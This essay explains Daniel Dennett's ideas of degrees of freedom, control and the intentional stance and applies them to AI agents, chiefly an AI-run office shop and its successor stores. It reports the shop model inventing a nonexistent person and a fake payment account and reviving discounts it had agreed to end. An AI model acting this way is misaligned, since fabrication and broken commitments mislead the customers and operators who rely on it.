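# Daniel Dennett on degrees of freedom and the intentional stance, applied to artificial agents

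## Dennett, control and the idea of an agent

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who wrote mostly about minds, evolution and free will. Two of his ideas bear on artificial agents, meaning machines or programs that take in information and choose actions, from a chess program to a language model with tools. The first starts from the engineering term "degree of freedom", which means an independent way in which a system can vary. Dennett held that each one is an opportunity for control, and that the system will drift unless something takes that opportunity. He also held that the best way to predict a complicated system is often to treat it as a rational agent, by working out what it should believe and want and expecting it to act on that. He called this the intentional stance.

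### A shop run by a language model

For about a month in the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic let one of its language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) prints part of the model's instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

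A language model on its own only produces text, so Andon Labs connected this one to tools. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the office's Slack channel and change the prices at the checkout. It also had an email tool for ordering goods and asking for physical help. The tool could not send real email. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler, without making this apparent to the model, and restocked the shelves. The model decided what to sell, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer people.

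The model did some of what anyone would expect of a shopkeeper. When an employee asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods, and it ordered more stock when supplies ran low. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and the shop as a whole lost money. On March 31 it described a conversation with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what triggered this episode or how the model recovered.

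Andon Labs has since signed a three-year lease on larger premises, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It told an agent called Luna, built on the later model Claude Sonnet 4.6, to create a store there for under $100,000 and turn a profit. SFist (2026) reports that Luna had the place ready for opening day but had not scheduled any staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes how Luna picks the goods and sets the prices. The firm's shops and cafés now run on groups of programs, in which a lead agent assigns procurement, logistics and customer messages to others. At the café, Fortune (2026) reports, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. People still do the physical work but do not make the decisions.

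Cases like these raise two questions. Who controls what the program does? And how can anyone predict it?

Several parties could be considered the controller of the office shop. Anthropic trained the model. Andon Labs wrote the instructions, chose the tools and ran the email account. The customers also had a good deal of influence, since they talked the model into offering discount codes and even giving things away. One customer asked why it offered Anthropic employees a discount when they made up nearly all of its customers. The model agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

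Predicting the model is no easier, because nobody can work out its next order by hand from the billions of numbers that make it up. An onlooker can instead reason from the goal in its instructions. A program that pursues profit should reorder popular drinks, which the model did, and accept $100 for a $15 six-pack of Irn-Bru, which it did not. Pleasing customers is another possible goal, since Anthropic suggested that training as a helpful assistant may have left the model far too willing to grant requests. That goal fits the discounts well but not the Irn-Bru offer, because an assistant bent on pleasing the customer would have bought the six-pack.

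### Dennett and his works

Dennett was born in Boston. He studied at Harvard, where the logician W. V. O. Quine was one of his mentors, and took his doctorate at Oxford in 1965 under Gilbert Ryle, who was best known for attacking the picture of the mind as a ghost inside a machine. He taught at Tufts University from 1971 and helped direct its Center for Cognitive Sciences for many years (Tufts Now, *Our Brains, Our Selves*, 2020). He died on April 19, 2024. The New York Times obituary called him "one of the most widely read and debated American philosophers" (quoted in NCSE, *Daniel C. Dennett, philosopher and evolution enthusiast, dies at 82*). Daily Nous (2024), a news site for philosophers, highlighted his contributions on intentionality and free will, which he worked on side by side for most of his career.

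Dennett's writing on prediction starts with *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer when playing against it: from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires that a rational player in its position would have. A decade later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), published in a volume drawn from Oxford's Herbert Spencer Lectures, made the bolder claim that anything whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. *The Intentional Stance* followed in 1987, and "Real Patterns" (1991) addressed the worry that beliefs an observer finds in this way may not really be there.

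Dennett wrote about control and freedom in parallel with his work on the intentional stance. *Elbow Room* (1984), subtitled *The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting*, came out of his 1983 John Locke Lectures. *Freedom Evolves* (2003) added an account of how such freedom could arise through natural selection and culture. Late in life he returned to the subject in two lectures, the 2019 Amherst lecture, "Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom", and the Romanell lecture, "Herding Cats and Free Will Inflation". He delivered the Romanell lecture to the American Philosophical Association in Chicago on February 28, 2020, according to Tufts University's *Publications*.

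### Beliefs, desires and what they are about

People routinely explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires, mostly without noticing. Someone might say that a friend took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Dennett gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without having studied mice in mazes. We reason that the mouse believes there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right because it can see both, and that it will go right because it wants to eat and avoid danger. Dennett added that even experimental psychologists who distrust such talk would struggle to design an experiment without expectations of this kind about their animals.

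Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, defined as aboutness, a property that a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Intentionality in this sense has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. The term comes from medieval philosophers and the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at something. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano revived it, arguing that all mental phenomena have intentionality and no physical ones do, so the mental cannot be a kind of physical thing. Dennett never accepted that conclusion, and in most of his work on prediction he tries to show how a purely physical system can properly be described as having beliefs.

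Aboutness is odd because it does not behave like ordinary relations between things. A person can sit on a chair only if the chair exists, but can want a two-ton diamond when no such diamond exists, and children believe things about Santa Claus. It also matters how the person thinks of the object. In an example from Dennett and Haugeland, Jones is the Mad Strangler, so a man sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anyone thinks. But the man can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless.

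To predict behaviour correctly, one has to describe the world as the agent takes it to be, errors included. The man will calmly take the seat beside Jones, though a predictor working from a complete and accurate description of Jones would expect the man to run. Similarly, the model in the office shop for a time told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up, and knowing the real account number would not have helped anyone predict what it told them.

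Readers may also take the word "agent" to mean more than Dennett did. In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, the abstract for a lecture series, Dennett (2018) gave a robot, an animal and a human being as examples of agents. He defined autonomy as self-control and called it a basic feature of life, one that bacteria, oak trees and ants have in a simple form. That simple form requires sensitivity to whatever in the surroundings matters to the system, but nothing like consciousness. So one can ask who controls a shopkeeping program, and how much of the control is its own, without first settling whether the program has experiences.

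### Causing and controlling

To control something, in Dennett's sense, is to be able to drive it into whichever of its normal states one wants. This usually takes feedback, which is information about how things are going that arrives in time to affect the next step. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then measures the temperature again. Without the measurements, the heating would still affect the room, but nothing would hold the temperature at 20 degrees.

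Causation and control are therefore different things, and Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrated the difference by contrasting ballistic flight with remote control, using the examples of a rifle bullet and a guided missile. A marksman causes the bullet to land where it does by choosing when and in what direction to fire, but he cannot control it once it has left the barrel. If a gust of wind pushes it to the left, or the target steps aside, the bullet misses. A guided missile can meet the same gust and still hit, because its guidance system repeatedly detects that it is off course, works out a correction and moves the fins. The missile's flight is caused throughout, just as the bullet's is, but the missile also has a loop that uses information about the error to reduce it.

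The control loop can run through a person on the ground who watches a screen and sends commands, which makes the control remote, or it can sit entirely inside the missile. Dennett uses "autonomy" for the second case, where control is inside the system rather than with someone else.

The distinction matters for free will because of determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards, including human choices. Many people feel that if determinism is true, nobody is free. Philosophers who agree are called incompatibilists. Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be true, and Dennett was among the best known of them. In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, partly transcribed in Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020),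 he dismissed the traditional picture of a brain "shielded from causation" as "crap". In the Amherst lecture, Dennett treats free will as an especially powerful ability to control oneself, which does not depend on whether determinism is true.

The example of the bullet and the missile gives Dennett some support. If determinism holds, it holds for both, yet only the missile can correct its course, so determinism cannot be what decides whether a thing is under control. Like the marksman who has fired the bullet, the distant past may be among the causes of what a person does today, but it cannot respond to what the person does and correct it. Incompatibilists are unlikely to find this sufficient. They object that people did not choose the causes that made them what they are, just as the missile did not choose its target, and this objection does not depend on the past controlling anyone. The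 biologist Jerry Coyne, whose website hosts the transcript, is a determinist like Dennett but would give up the idea of free will altogether. They disagree largely over whether the kind of self-control Dennett describes should be called free will.

This distinction helps identify who controlled the shop. Anthropic's training and Andon Labs' instructions shaped everything the model did later, much as aim shapes a bullet's flight, but neither could by itself correct a bad price in the third week. The employee who objected to the discounts had feedback, since he could see the prices, and he could act on it by writing to the model. But the effect of his objection wore off in days, so he had influence rather than control. The model used feedback to control its inventory well, tracking stock and reordering in time. It had less success controlling profit, because although it had the sales figures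 and could change prices, it raised a price in response to high demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95.

### How the two ideas connect

The more ways a system can vary, the harder it is for anyone outside to control them all. Dennett's favourite example is a drone, whose pilot needs a joystick or button for each kind of movement. An observer who cannot set or even track every variable may still be able to predict the system at a higher level by attributing goals and beliefs to it. If a designer cannot steer every variable from outside, they can build the control into the system and let it steer itself. The intentional stance is meant for predicting machines of this kind.

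## Degrees of freedom and the limits of outside control

In engineering, a machine's degrees of freedom are the numbers describing its position that can change independently of one another. A hinged door has one, the angle at which it stands open. A flying drone has six, three for its location and three for its tilt and heading. The robot arm in Samuel Ratnam's essay *Autonomy, Freedom and Control* has five, because it can rotate at the base, bend at each of three elbow joints, and open or close its pincer.

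Dennett saw each degree of freedom as a need for control as well as an opportunity for it. An extra joint might let a robot arm reach behind a pipe. But the joint will sag under its own weight unless a motor holds it up, and something has to control the motor.

In Dennett's drone example, the pilot can't control anything that has no knob or joystick. If the camera under the drone can swivel but the pilot has no button for swivelling it, it will point wherever the wind and the vibration of the motors leave it. The pilot also needs feedback. If the video link freezes, he can still move the drone, but he can't reliably fly it anywhere in particular.

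### What counts as control

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett defines control as the ability to drive a thing into whichever of its normal states one wants. The definition is limited to normal states, since a driver can control a car that won't fly. It also requires that the controller be able to get the state she wants, which excludes much of what people loosely call control. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, illustrate Dennett's point with a pair of dice. In a deterministic world, the movements of the thrower's arm and hand settle how the dice land, but she does not control the dice because she cannot get a double six when she wants one.

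Dennett also described a weaker sense of control, which he attributed to the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. In this sense A controls B when "changes in A are reliably reflected or registered in changes in B", and neither has to want anything. The sun controls a sunflower in Skinner's sense, because the flower turns as the sun moves, but not under the main definition.

The choice between the two senses can reverse a judgment about whether an agent has gained or lost control over itself. Babcock and McShea apply the weaker sense to dung beetles, which walk away from a dung pile in a straight line by steering with polarised light from the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view overhead, the beetles could not navigate away from the pile. On Babcock and McShea's account, a shielded beetle has more control over itself than before, because no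 outside light is directing its path. They know that this sounds odd and regard it as a virtue of their view.

The shielded beetle has less control by the definition in *Elbow Room*, because it can no longer get itself to where it is trying to go. This seems the better conclusion for machines, since disconnecting a drone's sensors would not give the drone more control over its flight. The rest of this report therefore uses the stronger definition of "control".

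Even the stronger definition does not require control over every force that acts on B. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, takes this point from *Elbow Room* and adds the example of a footballer taking a free kick, who cannot control the wind but can allow for it or even use it. Control also comes in degrees, and Babcock and McShea note that a minivan gives its driver less control than a Porsche does.

### Counting what the operator leaves open

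A robot arm with six joints, each of which can be in ten positions, has a million possible postures. An operator with four knobs can fix four of the joints, but the other two remain free, so every setting of the knobs leaves a hundred postures open. Although she has ruled out 99.99 per cent of the postures, she may still be unable to make the arm pick up a cup.

The effect of the missing knobs depends on which joints lack them. If one of those joints is the shoulder, the whole arm swings with it, but if both are in the wrist, the operator can still get the hand to roughly the right place.

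An agent that acts in steps has far more possibilities. With ten options at each of twenty steps, it has 10<sup>20</sup> possible paths. At a billion paths per second, a computer would need more than 3,000 years to inspect them all. A supervisor who dictated the agent's choice at five of the steps would leave 10<sup>15</sup> paths open. If she instead let the agent make every choice but cut its options from ten to two each time, about a million paths (2<sup>20</sup>) would remain.

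She would have to dictate fourteen of the twenty steps to get down to a million. So limiting what an agent can do at every step can be more effective than intervening now and then. Andon Labs did something like this in the office shop, where the model's email tool could not send real email.

A related, more general theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, published his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" here means the number of distinct states or actions available. The law concerns a regulator that tries to hold some outcome steady by choosing a response to each disturbance. A short counting argument proves the law in its simplest form.

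Suppose that a regulator has three possible responses and faces twelve possible disturbances. Suppose also that if it gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. With only three responses to go round, it must use at least one of them for four or more disturbances, and those will lead to at least four different outcomes. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

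To hold the outcome to a single value, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

*Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (Dennett, 2018) discusses the control of very large numbers of degrees of freedom without citing Ashby or relying on his theorem. Ashby's law concerns the disturbances that a regulator has to cancel, whereas Dennett is concerned with the ways in which the system itself can vary. A six-jointed arm has more degrees of freedom than a garden gate on a single hinge, but the arm may face few disturbances in a quiet room, while the gate faces many in a gale.

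The two counts coincide when the uncontrolled parts of a system are the source of the disturbances. If vibration can shake the two joints without knobs into any of their hundred combinations, the operator can do nothing about it. In Ashby's terms, she has only one response, so a hundred outcomes remain.

The theorem's assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes does not always hold. A heavy base absorbs many small vibrations without anyone having to respond. Designers can therefore reduce the need for control by making a system insensitive to whatever they cannot regulate.

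A controller with enough responses may still choose the wrong one. Ratnam's essay cites a later result, the Good Regulator Theorem, which he summarises as the claim that controlling a system requires a model of it. The model can be very simple. Ratnam points out that a thermostat's model can leave out the number of chairs in the room.

### Hard to control and hard to predict

Adding degrees of freedom to a system may affect control and prediction differently, though it is easy to confuse being hard to control with being hard to predict. The effect on prediction may also depend on whether the aim is to forecast every detail of what the system does or only how things turn out.

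In still air, anyone with a ballistics table can predict where the marksman's bullet will land, but nobody can control it once it is fired. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is also predictable. It will be within a degree or so of the setting tomorrow morning, even though nobody can forecast the path of any one of the room's roughly 10<sup>27</sup> air molecules for long. The thermostat does not need to predict those paths either, just as the guided missile does not need to forecast gusts.

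Outcomes can be predictable without any control. One die can land on any number from one to six. The total of a thousand dice will almost always fall between 3,300 and 3,700, although nobody controls any of them. Adding more dice makes the average easier to predict, because the throws are independent and high and low ones tend to cancel out.

An agent's choices are seldom like this. One choice can outweigh all the others, as it could have in the office shop when the model told customers to pay into a nonexistent account.

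A forecaster may still have far less to predict than the number of paths suggests. Suppose that at each of its twenty steps a shopkeeping program orders one crate of one of ten drinks. There are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of orders, but what ends up on the shelves depends only on the total ordered of each drink, and there are 10,015,005 ways to divide twenty crates among ten drinks. Someone who knows which drinks sell well, and that the program is trying to make money, can rule out most of them.

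A system that one party controls may also be unpredictable to another. A skilled pilot can have tight control of a drone while a bystander has no idea where it will go next. If the bystander learns that the pilot is delivering a parcel to the house on the corner, she can predict where the drone will land, though perhaps not its route. She still has no control over the drone, but knowing what the pilot wants helps her predict its destination better than a detailed record of each rotor's speed would.

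### What to think about next

Dennett applied the idea of degrees of freedom to thought as well as movement. In an interview with Tufts Now, he said that a person has millions of them, because besides where to put one's arms or feet, there is the question "what do I think about now?" In his Nijmegen lectures, he presents this as a problem that people face at every moment and never really solve.

An exercise in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* illustrates how much degrees of freedom vary between creatures. Dennett asks readers to close their eyes and imagine putting a plastic wastebasket over their head and climbing hand over hand up a stout rope. Most people can imagine this easily, even if they could not climb the rope. A captive chimpanzee may be familiar with both baskets and ropes, but Dennett doubts that anyone yet knows whether it can imagine combining them. For invertebrates,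 he suggests that feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating, plus a few others such as exploring and sleeping, might cover all their degrees of freedom.

Language greatly enlarges the range. In the Nijmegen lectures, Dennett describes words as labels or landmarks that hold attention on a thing, so that one can notice more about it and combine it with other things. He mentions Chaser, a border collie whose owner said it had learned over a thousand words, and says that the learning gets easier after the first dozen. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten ideas can form 45 different pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. Dennett concludes that language brings "more problems of self-control" along with more ways of thinking.

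Dennett's claim that a mind has millions of degrees of freedom stretches the engineering term. The joints of a robot arm can be listed and moved separately, but nobody has a list of the independent dimensions of thought, and what a person is thinking now affects what can occur to them next. Dennett accepts that the state of the brain at any moment limits the thoughts available. He gives no method of counting, so "millions" is best read as "very many". The need for control still applies to thought, since someone trying to finish a tax return has to keep many other thoughts from taking over.

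Dennett denies that any single part of the brain does this job. He proposes that temporary coalitions of interests compete and cooperate, and that control emerges from this process. He compares it to electrical generators linked in parallel, which together keep a steadier frequency than any of them would alone. Engineers speak of a "virtual governor" because the system behaves as if a single device were regulating it. The generators show that regulation is possible without a central regulator, but whether the brain regulates thought this way is a question for neuroscience.

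Experimenters hold most of this variety fixed, which Dennett calls clamping. They tell a volunteer to press one button for a tone and another for a click, and otherwise to keep still. Dennett praises a brain-imaging study of humour by Amir and colleagues as an ingenious example of clamping. Volunteers saw very simple drawings that could be described plainly or humorously. One drawing could be described as two small ellipses inside a larger one, or as a close-up of a pig looking at book titles in a library.

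Dennett contrasts this with the *New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest, which draws thousands of entries. He argues that if an experimenter asked volunteers to invent captions freely, their responses would vary too much for statistical analysis.

Clamping produces clean data by removing the freedom that Dennett thinks most needs explaining. A multiple-choice test similarly restricts a language model to, say, four answers per question. Running a shop for a month would give the model far more options, so a high test score is weak evidence of how it would run the shop.

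### Parts that move together

The human body looks like a counterexample to Dennett's claim, because it has many moving parts, yet people reach for a cup without apparent effort. University College Dublin's *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides, counts seven degrees of freedom in the joints of one arm: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. Several muscles move each joint, and each muscle consists of smaller units, so a more detailed count would be higher.

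The Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein argued that the body has too many degrees of freedom for the brain to control each one separately. Even the arm's seven joint movements are more than it needs to place the hand, because six numbers are enough to fix the hand's position and orientation. This is why a person can keep a palm flat on a table and still swing the elbow. Bernstein proposed that parts of the body move in coordination rather than independently.

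Coordination of this kind can make the arm much easier to control. If each of the seven joint movements had ten positions and varied independently, the arm would have ten million postures. If all seven always moved together in one fixed pattern, it would have only ten postures, and a single knob could control it.

The objection is right that a system with many parts can be easy to steer. But degrees of freedom are *independent* ways of varying, so a system loses degrees of freedom when its parts are linked. For example, each front wheel of a car could in principle turn by itself, but a linkage makes them turn together, so an engineer counts one degree of freedom for steering instead of two. Bernstein's point is therefore a reason not to estimate the difficulty of control by counting parts, but it does not refute Dennett's claim about independent variation.

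Fixed links also limit what a system can do. An arm whose joints moved in only one pattern might be able to wave, but it could not write. People avoid this limit by coordinating the same muscles differently for different tasks, such as throwing and writing. Something has to select the pattern for each task, and in a living body the nervous system does this. Much of the simplification therefore comes from control inside the system and is not available to an operator outside it.

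Dennett's own example of a hot-air balloon shows why his rule of one knob for each degree of freedom needs qualifying. The pilot can readily control only the balloon's height, by turning the heater on or off. But because the wind differs with height and terrain, an experienced pilot can use that one control to steer a course through three dimensions.

Ordinary quadcopter drones are similar. They have six degrees of freedom but only four independent controls, one for each rotor, so they have to tilt to fly forward. In both cases, knowledge of how the machine and its surroundings behave partly makes up for the missing controls. The balloonist still cannot go north on a day when no wind blows that way, and the quadcopter cannot hover in one place while tilted.

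Wheeler reports from *Elbow Room* that someone can also sometimes control a self-controlling agent by arranging its surroundings so that its own mechanisms lead it to act predictably. Ratnam contrasts a person in chains, who has lost degrees of freedom, with a person held at gunpoint, who has lost none but will probably do as the captor says. The captor does not need to control any of the victim's muscles directly, because the victim works out which movements to make.

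Instructions to a language model also leave the detailed choices to the model. Andon Labs instructed the model in the office shop to make a profit, but the model could still act in a vast number of ways. The firm's control therefore depended on how reliably the model would turn the instruction into suitable actions. The discount codes came back, which suggests that the model was not very reliable.

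Steering an agent this way also requires knowing something about its mind, or about whatever plays that part in a machine. The captor's threat works because the victim wants to live and believes the gun is loaded. A victim who thinks the gun is a toy may walk away.

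## How the intentional stance predicts behaviour

The captor takes the intentional stance towards his victim. Dennett explained this stance by comparing it with two other ways of predicting what a system will do. His example in the 1971 paper was a chess computer whose human opponent wants to predict its next move.

### The chess computer

The opponent could start from the machine's physical make-up and the laws of physics, which Dennett called the physical stance. She would need to know the state of every component and trace the energy of her keystrokes through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but that the number of variables would overwhelm any calculator. People do take the physical stance towards computers when something has gone wrong. Even someone who can't play chess can predict that a computer won't reply if it is unplugged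 or flooded.

From the design stance, the opponent assumes that the machine works as its makers designed it to. She follows the program's instructions to find the reply to her move, and can ignore what the parts are made of. She can also choose how much detail to go into, from single transistors and switches up to whole sections of the program that generate strategies and test their consequences. Dennett pointed out in *True Believers* that people predict alarm clocks in this way, expecting the alarm to sound at the time set without caring whether a spring or a battery drives the clock. The prediction fails if a part breaks, or if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

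Following a chess program's steps by hand to predict its next move takes far too long, even when nothing is broken. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best programs had already become too complex for their designers to predict in this way. Someone could run a second copy of the program to see its move, but she would need the same version and settings, and about as much computing time as the original uses.

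A chess player can use the intentional stance to predict a computer opponent's moves without knowing its circuits or program. She treats the computer as a rational agent and works out its best move, given its goals, the rules of chess and the information it has, including any misinformation. She assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so her prediction can fail if the machine breaks down or the program has a weakness. She cannot detect such a weakness by looking only for good moves.

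The right stance to take towards a chess computer depends on the task. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for playing against it, the design stance for improving its program, and the physical stance for repairing the machine. The same person can do all three and change stance with each task.

### Working through a position

*True Believers* breaks the intentional stance into steps. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs.

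The computer is playing Black, and it is Black's turn. Black has a king on g8, behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a rook on a4. White has a king on g1, behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a rook on e1 and a knight on d4. Black's rook can take the undefended knight. But if it does, White's rook will give checkmate on e8, because the black king's own pawns block its escape.

Dennett starts by assuming that a system is perfectly rational, and revises that assumption downwards when the system's performance gives reason to. A perfectly rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real system does. But the prediction only requires the system to draw the conclusions that matter in its current situation. Here, the computer has to be able to look one move beyond its own.

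The basic rule is to attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have. Dennett makes this more usable by specifying those beliefs as all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. The chess computer has received every move of the game, so it ought to know where the pieces are and conclude that taking the knight leads to checkmate.

Dennett's rule needs the word "relevant" because someone who has spent an hour in a crowded room could have worked out the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but almost certainly didn't. He admits that the rule still attributes slightly too much, since people forget even important things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which need a special explanation. A man may believe something false because a clever friend told him so and he had no reason to doubt the friend. Similarly,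 the chess computer would be wrong about the position if its opponent had mistyped a move.

**Desires.** The predictor again attributes what the system ought to want. For people, Dennett begins with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, then adds whatever they believe is the best means to these ends. Speech allows much more specific attributions. A man can say that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, which nobody could work out from his behaviour alone.

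The chess computer ought to want to give checkmate, avoid being checkmated and win pieces. The relative strength of these desires matters, because a computer that cared most about winning pieces would take the knight. The predictor should also leave out desires that only a human player would have. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dennett noted that the chess computers of the time could not be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing the other players' respect, and that they did not know when to accept a draw.

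Black has eighteen legal moves. Nine of them, including the capture of the knight, let White give checkmate at once. Moving the rook to a1 gives it away, and advancing the f-pawn two squares gives away the pawn. Bringing the rook back to a8 prevents the checkmate but stops attacking the knight. The other six moves, the king to f8 and five pawn moves that open an escape square for the king, prevent the checkmate and keep the knight under attack. The opponent should expect one of these six, though she has little basis for saying which. She can be much more confident that the computer won't take the knight this turn.

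According to Dennett, when a prediction fails, people first revise what they think the other party knows or wants, and only later question its rationality. So if the chess program takes the knight when its opponent predicted it wouldn't, she will probably check whether she has overlooked a defence.

Adjusting the attributed beliefs and desires after seeing the behaviour is sensible, but if the predictor can always do this, no behaviour will ever count against her. The psychologist B. F. Skinner similarly suspected that all talk of beliefs and desires fitted the data too easily. The predictor can avoid this problem by settling the attributions before the behaviour occurs. In an example anyone could test, Dennett predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five, and the rest would have misheard, slipped up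 or refused to cooperate.

### Which things are intentional systems

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A decade later, in *True Believers*, he required the behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy. Neither definition mentions consciousness or what the system is made of. The 1971 paper left open whether such a system really has beliefs, but *True Believers* counts anything that meets the stricter test as a genuine believer.

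The stricter wording helps with the problem that anyone can make up beliefs and desires for anything. Dennett's example was the lectern he was speaking from. If we assume that it is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay where it is.

Everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and the story about its beliefs was made up to fit that fact and yields no further predictions. The goals attributed to the chess computer, by contrast, yield predictions about positions that neither player has ever seen. The test is whether the predictor learns something from the stance that she did not already know and could not easily have found out another way.

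Under Dennett's definition, being an intentional system is a matter of degree. The intentional stance yields a few successful predictions about a thermostat, which an engineer could make just as easily from its design. It yields many more about a chess computer. Dennett doesn't say how many successful predictions make something an intentional system, and it is hard to see what could justify a particular number.

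### Why it is cheap

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared the effort that prediction takes from each stance, using the Game of Life, a simple simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. The world is a grid of square cells, each either on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on, and otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the whole future of the grid without error, so the physical stance works perfectly here.

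Mathematicians have shown that some patterns of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, so they could run a chess program. Dennett imagines a vast pattern of this kind playing chess against itself. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, or at least 10<sup>17</sup> updates. An observer who realised that the pattern was playing chess, and knew which cells stood for which moves, could just look for White's best move.

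The intentional stance reduces the calculation needed for prediction to a similar degree outside simulations. It is easy to predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, but Dennett thinks nobody will ever be able to calculate this by tracing the light into his eyes and the chemical signals along his nerves.

The shortcut works because the predictor and the system are solving the same problem. Two people who add up a restaurant bill correctly will get the same total, even if one does it in her head and the other uses a calculator. Likewise, if a position has one clearly best move, a good program and a good human player will both find it, however differently they search. The predictor can ignore the program's mechanism because the programmers designed it to find good moves. In living things, much of this design comes from natural selection. Dennett argued that one could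 take the intentional stance even towards creatures on a distant planet that might sense the world using radar, by working out what they needed and what threatened them.

So the intentional stance should work when there is reason to think a system is well designed and the other stances are impractical. But its success reveals little about the design. For example, the mathematicians' answers don't show how a brain multiplies. Dennett compared attributing beliefs to taking out a loan of intelligence. A science of the mind must eventually repay the loan by explaining the intelligent behaviour through parts that are not themselves intelligent.

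The restaurant bill also suggests a difficulty, since someone who can't add can't predict the total. Similarly, Dennett noted that his predictions would suffer if the computer was better than he was at finding good moves. In 1971 strong players could still beat the machines. Now the best chess programs are far stronger than any human, and their opponents often can't tell why a move is good, let alone predict it. Yet a beginner playing such a program can predict with near certainty that she will lose, even though she can't predict the moves that will beat her.

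### The Martian and the Earthling

Dennett's best-known illustration of this gap between path and end grew out of an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. It involves Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without thinking of anyone as believing or wanting anything. Dennett has one of them compete with an Earthling at predicting what will happen next.

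They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Her side of the conversation shows that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

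The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate an enormous number of events that the Earthling knows nothing about. For example, the car avoids a collision by slowing down at an intersection five miles from the house, and the Martian has to calculate the other vehicle's course over hundreds of metres. The Earthling's success looks like magic to him because he can't see how she knew that the man who got out of the car at the shop would get back in.

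The Earthling can predict that the driver will come home because, whatever happens on the way, he will still want to get there. If the road is closed he will take another, and if the first shop has no wine he will probably try a second. He notices when something is about to stop him and adjusts, much as the guided missile corrects for a gust. Many possible routes end in the same driveway because he keeps steering towards it. The Earthling can therefore ignore the differences between the routes, while the Martian has to calculate each one separately.

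Dennett had made a related point about laboratory animals. Suppose that a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food, and the experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. A law connecting the stimulus to the mouse's bodily movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Someone who thinks that the mouse wants food, and that it believes the bar delivers food, will predict a fifth step.

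The story of the dinner guest is a little unfair to the Martian. The Earthling already knows about cars, wine shops and the importance of impressing one's boss, and without this knowledge she would have learned very little from the telephone call. The Martian can also predict more than she can, including the route and the minute of arrival. If the two cars were going to collide, the Martian would know that no car would arrive, while the Earthling would still expect the driver to turn up with wine. Her method is good at predicting outcomes that the driver can control, but it can't predict a collision that the driver doesn't see coming.

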